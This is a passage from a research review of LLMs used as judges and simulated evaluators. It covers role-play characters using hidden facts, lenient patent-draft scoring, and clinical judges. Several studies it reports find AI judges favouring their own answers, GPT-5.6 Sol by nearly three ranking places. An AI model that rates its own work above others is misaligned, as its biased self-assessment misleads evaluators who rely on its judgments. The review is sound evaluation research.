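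For items with a bad record, the average gap was only 0.08 points, which could be due to chance, but it combined two opposite effects. The models rated real household chemicals and food additives 0.36 points below their twins, but real brands and civic organisations 0.44 points above theirs. A real company may seem more trustworthy than a made-up name, even if its record is poor. Lee and colleagues chose this grouping after seeing the overall result, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

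The study's main limitation is that it included no people who lacked the relevant knowledge. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to "Psyllyer humb", because "husk" at least sounds like food. Some evidence supports this concern. With no persona, the models rated the invented counterparts of good items 0.79 points above those of bad items, so the names carried hints. This effect was fairly small compared with that of openly using knowledge, since expert personas rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones. The results show that the instruction did not make the models treat real and invented items alike, but they do not show how far the models' ratings were from those of uninformed people.

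### Characters who use facts they could not have

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested knowledge that a model gets from its prompt instead of its training. In one of the 480 scenes, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion then asks what they said. Each scene had a twin with a different object and place, which allowed Zhang to subtract lucky guesses:

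net use = share of replies with the scene's own fact − share with the twin's fact

Across 11 models with downloadable weights, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for speech out of earshot. When asked separately, most of these models could correctly state what the character was able to hear and understand.

Five of six proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36. However, some of this success depended on the prompt's format. Changing the layout and wording of another set of scenes raised net use from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Testing a persona with one prompt therefore doesn't show that it will work with another.

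The most reliable remedy was to keep the hidden fact out of the prompt. In a second set of scenes, this reduced average net use of the fact by models with downloadable weights from 61 points to zero, and the characters could still report what they were entitled to know. Asking a model to list what its character could perceive before answering cut net use by 65% on average, but failed when the list included the hidden fact.

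Evaluators can withhold the answer key from a judge that plays a student, but they can't remove what the model learned in training, which is the knowledge Lee and colleagues tested. Zhang's scenes were also short and built from templates, with one hidden fact each, so the task was much simpler than grading an essay from a beginner's viewpoint.

### How a machine judge can rank well and still be too lenient

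A machine judge that replaces an expert must detect what the expert would notice and give it similar weight, but it doesn't have to avoid using knowledge, as a stand-in for a less knowledgeable evaluator does. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) compared a machine judge with a patent attorney on 22 matched patent drafts. Both scored the drafts from 1 to 10 on five criteria, and the researchers averaged the machine judge's scores over five runs.

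| Criterion | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average score minus the attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the figures | 0.825 | +2.61 |
| Strength of the disclosure | 0.624 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.207 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.103 | +0.06 |
| Resistance to legal objections | 0.042 | +1.58 |
| **Overall** | **0.717** | **+1.85** |

The high overall correlation of 0.717 depends heavily on the scores for the figures and the disclosure. The judge's scores were almost unrelated to the attorney's on whether a draft would survive objections, including the objection that the invention is obvious. With only 22 drafts and one attorney, the true correlation there could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.45. The weak correlation for claims may overstate the disagreement, because the two sets of scores differed by only 0.32 points on average and probably varied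 too little to produce a strong correlation.

A correlation shows whether two graders rank drafts similarly, not whether they apply the same standard.

| Draft | Attorney | Lenient judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| **Average** | **4.5** | **7.5** | **4.5** |

The lenient judge's scores correlate perfectly with the attorney's, so a client who wants the best draft can safely use it. But if the client files every draft that scores at least 6, the lenient judge approves all four and the attorney only one. Subtracting 3 from each of the lenient judge's scores fixes this. The erratic judge's scores have the same average as the attorney's but zero correlation with them, so shifting them all by the same amount would not help.

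Using a judge's comments to revise work also risks tailoring it to that judge. Over several rounds of revision, one drafting model's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the judge's comments and to 6.33 without them. Koike-Akino and colleagues caution that such tailoring may explain part of the improvement, so an attorney might not see the same gain.

Some AI judges are both lenient and poor at ranking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct analysis and graded written papers for a Polish legal examination. It gave higher scores than the examining committee and barely distinguished much better papers from much worse ones. Other judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge failed 10.8% of answers about statutes that human raters passed, and passed only 0.9% that they failed. It sometimes rejected answers that were correct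 but not specific enough. Lowering every AI judge's scores by a standard amount would therefore make some judges less accurate.

### Clinical answers and self-preference

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers to medical questions in their own specialties. The answers came from three general models and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The three general models then judged the same pairs of answers with the names removed. Kendall's tau measures how well each model's ranking of the tools matched the physicians'. It is the share of tool pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The four tools form six pairs on each of five criteria, or 30 in total.

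| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Random guessing would get about 15 pairs right. The AI judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the rest of the ranking, and their preferences were more extreme. The physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on every criterion, but as a judge, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and clinical usefulness.

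Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate and often disagreed with one another. OpenEvidence ran the survey and supplied most of the questions, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it invited completed the evaluation. These are reasons to be cautious about OpenEvidence's win, but they matter less when comparing the AI judges with the physicians, because both saw the same answers.

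Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference more directly. Eight models from four companies answered 620 of these clinical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average place given by the other seven judges − place given by its own model

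If a model ranks its own answer first and the other judges rank it fourth on average, its self-preference is 3. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models cannot all have been right about their own answers, because they ranked them at about 3.4 on average, while the eight places in a ranking average 4.5. No physicians ranked these answers, so a particular model might still have been right about its own.

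A model can also favor its own answers without scoring them leniently. Compared with the other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale but ranked them 2.22 places higher, because it was even stricter with its competitors' answers.

Hiding the models' names would not remove the effect, since they were already hidden and revealing them slightly reduced it. Removing the list of criteria did not help either. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the models respond to familiar style or reasoning, and recommend using judges from several companies. A judge from another provider has no answer of its own to favour, but it may still lack an expert's judgement, and combining judges does not necessarily supply that. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the combined panel matched the physicians less well than Gemini did alone, although the panel included models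 judging their own answers.

### Fitting a model to the people it represents

A more promising repair is to train or adjust a model using the answers of the people it is meant to represent. Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, did this with students' answers to multiple-choice questions. Ormerod divided ability into 20 levels, with labels from "Critical" to "Exemplary", and trained models to reproduce how often students at each level chose each option, including the wrong ones. The aim was to recover a curve for each new question:

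chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. If b is 0 and a is 1, a student with an ability of −1 has a 27% chance of answering correctly and one with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance. If a is 2, the chances are 12% and 88%. A simulated student that matches only the average score would not reproduce this difference.

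The method matched or beat existing ways of predicting these values on a sixth-grade English test and a second set of exam questions, and did particularly well at estimating the value a. It needs real students' answers to start with, so it reduces but does not remove the need to test new questions on people.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) built AI judges to match expert judgment. They interviewed specialists about AI-written news answers, turned their reasoning into written standards, had other experts label examples, and revised each judge until its labels matched the experts'. They then tested the judges on new examples using F1, which combines the share of a judge's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. A perfect judge scores 1. The judges scored 0.81 for classifying sources, 0.97 for spotting state-controlled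 outlets and 0.86 for political neutrality.

The fitted judge also agreed with the experts about which sources were bad far more than two AI systems that had to invent their own standards did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 compared with 0.03 and 0.30. Part of that difference comes from the fitted judge having the experts' definition of a bad source, which the other two systems lacked. Its ratings of the sourcing of whole answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ratings. The research comes from Forum AI, a company that builds such judges. Two experts labelled the examples for each task, and other experts might have set different standards, just as equally qualified psychiatrists did for chatbots. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

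An evaluator with too few expert labels to build a new judge can adjust an existing judge's scores separately for each criterion. For the patent drafts, subtracting the overall excess of 1.85 points from every score would leave the disclosure scores 1.56 points too high on average and the claim scores 1.79 points too low. Subtracting 3.41 from the disclosure scores and almost nothing from the claim scores would correct both averages. Koike-Akino and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment but did not test it on new drafts. It would not change how the judge ranks the drafts, so an attorney should still judge whether a draft can survive legal objections.

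Evaluators who want to simulate a novice for safety tests have less data to use. They would need records of what real novices asked, misunderstood and did next. The conversations and notebooks from Active Site's laboratory trial are one possible source, although they involve older models.
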